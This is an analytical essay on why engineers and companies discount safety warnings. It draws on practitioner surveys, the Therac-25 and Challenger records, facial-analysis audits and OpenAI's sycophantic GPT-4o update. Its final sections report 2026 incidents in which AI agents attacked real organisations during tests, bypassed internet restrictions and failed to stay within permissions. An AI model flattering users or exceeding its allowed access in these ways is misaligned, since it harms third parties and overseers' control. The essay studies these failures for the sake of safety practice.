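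However, all 11 difficulties in the survey were circumstances like these. None of the statements let respondents say that they thought the work was pointless or preferred not to know the answer. The list came from the interviews, and people seldom name their own reluctance as an obstacle. The survey is therefore good evidence that developers face practical problems, but almost no evidence about whether they are also unwilling.

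### Leaving safety to someone else

Half of Gao's interviewees trusted the company that supplied a model to have made it safe, often because of its reputation. Four relied on the popularity of a model, dataset or software library. An earlier study of 28 organisations, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), found the same habit among people responsible for security. One said their organisation bought machine learning as a service and counted on the provider to make it robust. Many security analysts also assumed that the algorithms in widely used machine-learning software had already been shown to withstand attack.

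Relying on a supplier is sensible when the supplier knows more and has better tests, but it becomes dangerous when each side assumes the other has checked. Suppose the clinic engineer had built her model on a supplier's language model, and the supplier's tests caught 80% of dangerous faults. If her own tests caught 80% of the rest, 4% of the faults would get through. If she left the testing to the supplier, 20% would. The supplier's tests might catch none of the faults that appear only in messages from this clinic's patients.

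One of Gao's interviewees probably made the product safer by handing over a decision. When the work involved sensitive customer data, this developer consulted the legal or compliance team, "and if they say no, I just stop". The developer knew they lacked expertise and was willing to give up the work on someone else's judgement. Another interviewee described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures. Both passed responsibility to someone else, but only the compliance team could prevent the harm.

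Trust in a supplier is a more plausible reason for skipping safety tests when an engineer also accepts the supplier's figures for speed and accuracy. If she measures those herself, trust explains little. She may have no good safety test, her manager may reward her only for speed and accuracy, or she may not want to find a problem.

### Why models go undefended against attack

In adversarial machine learning, an attacker exploits how a model learns or makes decisions, for example by making it reveal its training data or by crafting an input that it will misjudge. All 28 organisations in the 2020 study said the security of their AI systems was important to their business, but only six, all large organisations or governments, were ready to assign staff to adversarial machine learning. One respondent said it "looks futuristic".

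*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports interviews with 15 practitioners, nine of whom believed that techniques they already had would work as defences. Some doubted that anyone would attack. "I'm not sure what the benefit is for whoever is trying to do that," one said. Yet the interviewees mostly accepted that ordinary security threats were real, and everyone who mentioned a defence mentioned a conventional one such as passwords or encryption. It seems more likely that they did not think of attacks on the model as a security problem than that they disliked security work in general, since that dislike would have made them resist conventional measures too.

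The belief that existing techniques offer protection could be partly correct, because a technique adopted for another reason can still stop an attack. Such measures came up in eight of the 15 interviews, and often they had become part of the development process without anyone connecting them with security. The interviews could not show whether the measures worked.

Knowledge of safety and security seems to affect what practitioners believe about risks, perhaps more than what they do about them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of the subject influenced how individuals perceived the threat. Field's AI experts were likewise more concerned if they were familiar with safety concepts. But in the industry survey, the number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had been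 exposed to threats or expected to become a target. A company may reasonably spend its money elsewhere if it has some basis for expecting no attack.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, questioned the usual explanation that AI systems lack defences against attacks because people lack knowledge. They interviewed practitioners and identified three obstacles. Employers gave staff little motivation and few resources to learn about such attacks, staff could not adequately assess how much risk they faced, and the structure and goals of their organisations favoured other work.

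These obstacles probably reinforce each other. An engineer who cannot estimate a risk has no figure to show a manager who asks why the risk should delay a product. Without the manager's support, she gets no time to learn how to estimate it. A course might teach her the method, but she would still need permission to spend two weeks applying it.

### Engineers who see a problem and cannot fix it

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers which ethical concerns they had and what they did about them, whereas most of this research starts from a danger the researchers chose. Their paper, *It's about power*, covers 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents, including people at non-profits, contractors and companies outside the technology industry.

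Their organisations' incentives limited what these engineers could do, and so did personal insecurity, such as being unable to afford to lose a job. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. Widder and colleagues argue that engineers need collective power to resolve ethical problems, and that programmes which only help them identify such problems are not enough.

This advice seems to conflict with that of Nahar and colleagues, whose stories were meant to help developers notice harms, but the two studies looked at different people. Nahar and colleagues sought out staff with little interest in responsible AI, while Widder and colleagues asked engineers to describe concerns they already had. A story about a neglected lift can help someone who has never thought about who might be hurt, but it doesn't help someone who has already raised the problem and lost the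 argument.

Engineers' accounts of their own powerlessness also need some caution. An engineer who went along with a project she thought harmful would probably rather remember having no choice than failing to try. Some of her account is easy to check, such as who had to approve the release and whether she ever raised her objection with them. Her fear of the consequences of pressing it is much harder to assess.

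When a review comes late, an engineer can have no say in whether a project goes ahead. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), drawing on experience, says that companies often apply ethical principles while engineers are building a system, long after a senior manager has decided to build it for a particular client. Some harms can be avoided only by refusing the client, and ethics staff often lack the power to do that. In such a company, an engineer may leave a form's section on harmful uses blank because the decision is already made.

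A survey of 421 developers suggests that many come to accept unwelcome information about their work. Over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), which reports research from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. These developers may have changed their minds about the project or had concerns all along. The finding does not show whether they had those concerns in time to change the project, or whether they tried.

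### Professional identity and climate change in Alberta

Engineers may also resist a claim because it threatens what their profession does and what makes them experts. Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer's *Science or Science Fiction?* (2012) analysed what 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists wrote about climate change. All belonged to the professional association in Alberta, a Canadian province with a large oil industry. A University of Alberta summary of the study describes five positions on climate change.

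| Position | Cause of climate change | What to do | How its supporters argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto activists | People | Regulate and keep to the Kyoto Protocol | Least antagonistic, and less likely to discredit others |
| Nature is overwhelming | A normal planetary cycle | Little would have any effect | Used more rational arguments, often to refute others |
| Fatalists | Nature and people | Nothing can be done | Not described |
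| Economic responsibility | Nature and people | Protect the economy above all | Claimed expertise, criticised opponents and used the most metaphor |
| Regulation activists | Several causes | Cut greenhouse gases and regulate emissions | Claimed expertise, with more emotion and hostility |

The Kyoto activists were the largest group and the regulation activists the smallest. Supporters of economic responsibility made up less than 10% of respondents. The four groups that saw some human influence on the climate made up about 67%, according to Scholars and Rogues' *Heartland Institute's James Taylor falsely claims a new study rejects climate consensus* (2013), which leaves at most a third who thought nature was overwhelming. Only 0.6% denied that the climate was changing.

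Respondents used their qualifications to present themselves as experts on the climate and to dismiss opponents, some of whom belonged to the same profession. Both supporters of regulation and people who wanted to protect the economy did this, so neither tactic is a good sign of which side has the evidence. Calm argument is not a reliable sign either, since the group that blamed nature for climate change argued more rationally than others and was furthest from the conclusion of climate science. This fits Kunda's point that motivated reasoners need a justification that seems reasonable.

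A writer at the Heartland Institute, a think tank, presented the study in *Forbes* as evidence that most scientists doubt that people are causing a climate crisis. About 84% of the respondents were engineers, and most members of the association worked for the oil industry or its regulators. Lefsrud and Meyer replied, in a letter that Scholars and Rogues reproduces, that their study was "not a representative survey". They had set out to identify the ways professionals argued about the climate, and their percentages could not show how common each view was, even among Alberta's engineers.

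A letter in Physics Today's *Another exchange on climate change* shows that survey results can depend heavily on who is sampled. In a survey it cites, 47% of 103 economic geologists, who study mining, oil and gas, agreed that human activity contributes significantly to changes in global temperature, compared with 89% of 1,749 publishing geoscientists. The letter suggests that some geologists' financial dependence on fossil fuels may explain their resistance. But the two groups may also have differed in how much they knew about current climate research, and people who already doubted the science may have been more willing to enter the oil industry.

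Lefsrud and Meyer found that senior staff were more likely than junior staff to oppose regulation, and that geoscientists were more likely than other respondents to be critical of it. Lack of authority cannot explain the senior staff's opposition, because they had the most authority. One possible explanation is psychological, that they had spent longer building the industry and had more to lose if it was harmful. Another is that oil companies promote people who share their outlook, and senior staff learn to speak for their employer. A single survey would show the same pattern either way, so researchers would have to follow people from the start of their careers to see whether their views changed after a promotion or had been different beforehand.

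An AI engineer's expertise is more relevant to her system than a petroleum engineer's is to the atmosphere, so she may well be right when she says that outsiders have misunderstood her model. The Alberta study is still a reason to ask for her argument as well as her qualifications, especially when her critic is a colleague with the same training.

### Unwilling, or without time, authority or knowledge

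Unwillingness is easiest to recognise when an engineer already has what she needs to act. The developer who told Nahar and colleagues that she would use the templates only if the organisation made them mandatory did not need permission to use them, and she evidently knew how to fill them in. She may still have been short of time, because a mandate would also have given her an excuse to set other work aside. For the same reason, if compliance improves after a company introduces a rule, the company cannot tell whether its staff had been reluctant or merely busy.

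The answer "there are no concerns" is harder to interpret. Anyone can give it in a few seconds, while raising a concern might mean a week of extra work. The person might also know too little to think of a concern, or might not want to find one in a project they helped build.

A company could distinguish between some of these explanations by having data scientists review one another's projects. Two people who had built similar systems would each spend an hour looking for harms in both systems, and a manager would promise that neither would have to fix what they found. If they saw little wrong with either system, they would probably need training or better examples. If each found serious problems in the other's system but none in their own, lack of knowledge or time could not easily explain the difference.

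Ownership would then be the most likely explanation, but not necessarily because of bias. The person who built a system may know about a safeguard that a reviewer cannot see. The company could ask both people to list such safeguards before they exchanged projects, and then test whether the safeguards worked. If they did, the engineer would have been right to see fewer problems. Lack of time, authority or knowledge would be a much weaker excuse for an engineer who read that the safeguards had failed and still saw no problem.

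## How engineers and companies responded to warnings before and after failures

After a serious accident, courts and investigators can obtain letters, memos and testimony that a company would normally keep private. These records show how people judged systems that they or their employers had built when lives and reputations were at stake. Two accidents from the 1980s are unusually well documented. In one, a manufacturer kept telling hospitals that its machine could not have hurt anyone. In the other, engineers warned against a launch and their managers overruled them.

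### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a cancer radiation machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs AECL's responses from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-rays required about 100 times as much beam current, so a turntable had to move the right equipment into the beam's path before each treatment. The older Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off if something was wrong. AECL left much of this protection to software in the Therac-25.

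In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without explaining the figure. A report of a burn would hardly change the mind of anyone who believed that estimate. Even if a burn were 1,000 times more likely after treatment in the wrong mode than in the correct one, Bayes' rule would put the probability of a wrong mode at only about 1 in 250,000.

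| Date | Warning | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | After a patient in Georgia was burned, the hospital's physicist asked whether the electron beam could fail to spread out | Its engineers said that this was not possible |
| July 1985 | A patient in Hamilton, Ontario, suffered a radiation injury | It suspected a faulty switch, redesigned the part and claimed to have made the hazard at least 100,000 times rarer |
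| January 1986 | A hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported an injury | It sent two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not be to blame |
| March 1986 | A patient in Tyler, Texas, felt a burning shock during treatment | It could not reproduce the fault, called an overdose impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | A second patient in Tyler was burned, and the hospital's physicist reproduced the fault | It reproduced the fault too, measured a dose of 25,000 rads and reported the accident to the US regulator |

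A normal dose was about 200 rads. Both patients in Tyler died from their overdoses.

AECL told the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar injuries, although it had investigated the one in Hamilton the previous summer, so each hospital saw a single unexplained burn. The staff in Yakima suspected the patient's heating pad and X-rayed it to compare its wires with the marks on her skin. They had taken AECL's confidence as evidence, and Leveson and Turner quote the hospital's physicist, who later explained that after such an enormous improvement in safety the staff "did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

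AECL also applied different standards of proof to different explanations. Its engineers could not reproduce the switch failure in Hamilton, but they accepted it as the likely cause and redesigned the part. When they could not reproduce an overdose in Tyler, they took this as a sign that none had occurred. Engineers might reason this way because they want the machine to be safe, or because they expect hardware to fail more often than software, which Leveson and Turner describe as a common habit among engineers. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that the belief that software does not fail was still widespread.

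The fault was also very hard to find because it appeared only when an operator corrected a prescription within about eight seconds, and AECL's engineers typed too slowly to trigger it. The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients without a serious accident. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because a machine that injured one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of treating 500 patients without injuring any. Still, it was reasonable for people in Tyler to find the record reassuring.

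Operators also had reasons to disregard the machine's warnings. One clinic sometimes had 40 dose-rate malfunctions in a day. The operator in Tyler testified that most malfunctions did not affect patients' safety, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. When the display showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, she pressed the key to continue.

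Once AECL had seen the fault for itself, it accepted that the fault was real, but it corrected the one line responsible and treated the error as unrelated to the rest of the software. The error should have lowered its engineers' confidence in all the software, since the same person had written it under the same process. In January 1987 a different software error gave another patient in Yakima an overdose. Early the next month AECL announced an independent check on the turntable's position, which a consultant and the Canadian regulator had requested in 1985. A week later, US and Canadian regulators told AECL to advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment.

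AECL's letters don't show what its engineers privately thought. The patient in Georgia had sued in November 1985, which gave the company a reason to avoid admitting anything. The programmer left AECL in 1986, and lawyers could not find out what training he had. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so information about how AECL developed and managed the software is incomplete.

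### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977, when a test showed that pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing.

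Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that had designed the joint, did not believe this would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests. Engineers at NASA were alarmed. One of them, Leon Ray, said leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and wrote two memos of protest that a colleague signed and sent to their superior. The commission found no reply to the memos. When tests in 1978 and 1980 also showed more movement than predicted, Thiokol questioned the measurements.

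In 1982 NASA's managers accepted that they could not count on the second O-ring in the shuttle's booster joint as a backup. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, but kept flying. In 1985, after a main seal had failed, NASA placed a formal restriction on launches, but the booster's project manager waived it for six flights in a row.

By January 1986 the two organisations had reversed roles, with Thiokol giving the warning and NASA resisting it. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C), and Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings too stiff to seal the joint in time. On a conference call the evening before, they advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. A NASA manager said he was appalled by this advice but would not launch against it, according to testimony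 to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

Thiokol's staff left the call for a discussion that was planned for five minutes but lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt that nobody was listening. A senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers decided to recommend the launch.

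Lund explained his vote by saying that NASA usually made Thiokol prove that its rockets were ready, but that evening his team had tried to prove that the booster would fail, and couldn't. An engineer who believed there was a 20% chance of disaster would have to allow the launch if the rule was to launch unless someone proved the rocket unsafe, but would have to stop it if the rule was to wait unless someone proved it safe. Because the rule can change the decision without any change in belief, Lund's vote is poor evidence that he had become more confident in the joint.

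The engineers' case also sounded weaker than it was. Boisjoly pointed out that a flight at 53°F had let an unusual amount of soot past a seal, but someone replied that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data to do so. The commission later added the flights without seal damage to the comparison. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had shown damage, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The commission chose that dividing line after the accident, which makes the pattern look somewhat clearer than it would have beforehand, but the undamaged flights still contained much of the evidence the engineers needed.

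The officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. After an earlier call that day, one NASA manager thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while another thought it was only raising questions. The second manager decided not to pass the matter up to those officials.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because she thought NASA's managers had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. In *Risk in the rules*, an interview with Davies (1996), she explains that the documents changed her mind. Actions that looked like violations to outsiders turned out to follow NASA's rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, she describes how her own mistakes led her to errors in the documentary record and then to a revised account of the accident.

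Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how behaviour that outsiders would consider deviant gradually becomes normal to people inside an organisation. At NASA, this happened through formal reviews. When engineers found a sign of danger, such as a scorched O-ring, they officially recorded it, studied the evidence, decided that the risk was acceptable and launched again. At the next review, they compared new damage with what they had accepted at the previous one, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it.

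A clinic could do the same with its model for sorting messages. Suppose the first version misses 2% of urgent messages, the nurses miss 4%, and the clinic accepts any new version whose miss rate is at most a tenth higher than the previous version's. The second version may miss 2.2% and the third 2.42%. After eight such updates, the model would miss 4.3% and be worse than the nurses, although every version had passed its review. Comparing each version with the nurses, or with the first version, would prevent this.

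Vaughan argues that engineers and managers developed their view of the joint together, unlike the popular story in which prudent engineers confront reckless managers. Boisjoly's testimony supports her account. He told the commission that test results had made him comfortable about continuing to fly in normal conditions. He objected on the night before the launch because the cold took the flight outside those conditions.

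The engineers had some grounds for their confidence. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they could inspect the O-rings only after a flight, and their repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. But 24 safe flights are statistically compatible with a risk of disaster as high as 12% per flight, so the scorched O-rings revealed more about the danger than the safe landings did.

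The pattern recurred even after it had been recognised. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after foam damaged its wing during launch, and Vaughan took part in the investigation. At a NASA lunch afterwards, a woman in tears told her she could not believe "we did this again".

### Applying the lessons to AI

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI companies are repeating the organisational mistakes behind such accidents. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They describe six recurring problems: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto users. An AI company, for example, may treat a good score on a safety test as proof that its product is safe for any user and any purpose.

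One example shows how people can resist a test without disputing it in public. Staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found how much the bank would lose if interest rates rose. The bank's risk department responded to this unwelcome result by changing the assumptions in its model, though the new assumptions may have seemed reasonable. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

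Kroll and colleagues doubt that encouraging people to speak up is enough. Boisjoly was free to speak, and it made no difference. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when others saw the criticism as a formality. They argue that a warning is more likely to change a decision if the organisation has agreed in advance that such a warning will be decisive. Such an agreement addresses the lack of authority that many engineers describe.

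Teams that keep large websites running offer a good example of deciding in advance how to respond to failures. A team may agree with management that a service will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If the service uses up this "error budget", the company delays new features until it is reliable again. Managers can usually override the rule, but they have to explain why afterwards. A clinic testing an AI system that detects strokes could likewise decide beforehand how many missed strokes would stop the launch, so that the engineer could not adjust the threshold to fit the result.

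The comparison has limits. A website's owner loses money when the site fails and so has a reason to keep it reliable, but an AI system may harm people who aren't its customers. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that safety may depend on regulation in that case. They also support their six lessons mainly with examples of disasters, which don't show how many successful organisations had the same faults.

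### Why ignored warnings seem so common

Inquiries into accidents nearly always find an ignored warning. This would be true even if engineers usually took warnings seriously. Suppose 1,000 products receive a safety warning before launch, and their makers act on 900 of the warnings and override the other 100.

| | Products | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Makers acted on the warning | 900 | 1 |
| Makers overrode the warning | 100 | 10 |

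Investigators would study 11 accidents and find an overridden warning in 10 of them. They might conclude that companies habitually ignore warnings, even though 90% of the companies had acted on theirs. They would never hear about the 90 companies that overrode a warning and had no accident. Some of these companies were lucky, and others had correctly judged that the warning was wrong.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer. The physicist's question about the Therac-25 in June 1985 now looks like an obvious alarm, but AECL's quality assurance manager remembered it as one of some "rather odd questions". Judging that response fairly would require knowing how many other odd questions AECL received that year and how many led nowhere. Vaughan tried to limit the effect of hindsight by reading pre-accident documents before interviewing the people involved. Vaughan (2024) also lists a later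 book on air traffic control, her "negative case" of a system that mostly gets things right. Finding out whether safe organisations treat warnings differently requires studies of such cases.

### Companies named in a public audit

An audit of facial-analysis software offers a better comparison because the researchers did not choose the companies after an accident. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how accurately three companies' products identified the gender of people in photographs, and found that they did worst on women with darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the same products again a few months after the first audit was published, along with products from two other companies.

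| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, second audit | Errors on all faces, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit made far fewer errors in the second. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still made about as many errors on darker-skinned women as the named companies had originally. This suggests that being named publicly gave companies a strong reason to act. Information about a competitor's product may have much less effect, even though Amazon and Kairos could have read it as a warning about their own products.

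The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment. The first audit did not test Amazon's and Kairos's products, so they may have been improving quickly from an even worse position. The named companies may also have started work on better versions before they heard about the audit. Both audits used the same photographs, so a company could have improved its score partly by preparing for similar faces. The audits measured only how the products performed, so the results do not show whether any engineer had changed their mind about them.

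Amazon disputed the second audit. Matt Wood, an executive at its cloud-computing business, objected that the researchers had not used the latest version of the software. He said Amazon had tested a newer version on more than 12,000 images and found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. He also argued that identifying someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are, and that police should rely on a match only if the software reported 99% confidence.

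These objections differ in strength. An outdated version is a good reason to run the test again, and outsiders could have settled the question if Amazon had let them repeat its own test. Amazon was right to distinguish the two tasks, but that doesn't answer the finding, because the researchers had tested gender classification. As with the clinic engineer's complaint about mislabelled messages, the most revealing question is whether Amazon would have objected to the method if its product had ranked first.

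### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests showed good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers who had tried it by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

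The user trial could reveal little about sycophancy, although it seemed more objective than the testers' impressions. People tend to like both better models and models that flatter them, so a favourable trial was about as likely whether or not the model was sycophantic. The training had a similar weakness. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

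The testers' unease was vague, but it was the only evidence relevant to the problem. A fair judgement of whether OpenAI should have listened to them would require knowing how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, which OpenAI does not report.

OpenAI said it would begin treating problems with a model's behaviour, such as unreliability or deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and invite some users to try updates early. These changes gave testers' doubts more authority, much as Kroll and colleagues recommend. However, this is the company's own account, which presents the launch as an honest misjudgement. Outsiders cannot check what the testers said, how strongly they said it or who overruled them.

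### Pauses and a shelved release in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies reported stopping work in response to evidence about their own models. In the best-known case, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed in July that it had been the target of a cyberattack. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers had probably been its own AI agents, which it had been putting through a cybersecurity test, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

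OpenAI then restricted its own use of an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company said in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk, and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers in early September.

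In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Some of these tests took place as early as April. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

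Both companies acted much faster than AECL had. OpenAI did not insist that its agents could not have been responsible. It restricted Astra because it could not show that the model was below the critical level, without waiting for proof that it was above it. This reversed the burden of proof that Lund had faced. But the companies also had much clearer evidence than AECL had in its early reports of burns, since real organisations had been attacked and there were computer records to examine.

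In September OpenAI stopped another training run and then announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Press reports disagree about the cause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) connects the pause with an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) connects it with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. If the September incident was the cause, OpenAI reacted within days, but if the cause was the summer's probing, it may have tolerated several incidents before it acted.

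At the end of September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described how OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. This is close to the clinic example, in which a test fails shortly before a launch. Giving up the launch date would have been a setback for a company competing to release the best model.

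The decision still does not show what the engineers who built the model believed. Some may have thought the test too strict and lost the argument, as Boisjoly did. Others may have wanted to stop months earlier. Managers could also have shelved the model mainly because another incident would bring lawsuits or new regulation, without becoming any less confident in it. To learn whether the tests changed the engineers' minds, OpenAI would have had to ask them privately how safe they thought the model was, once before the results arrived and once afterward, before management announced its decision.
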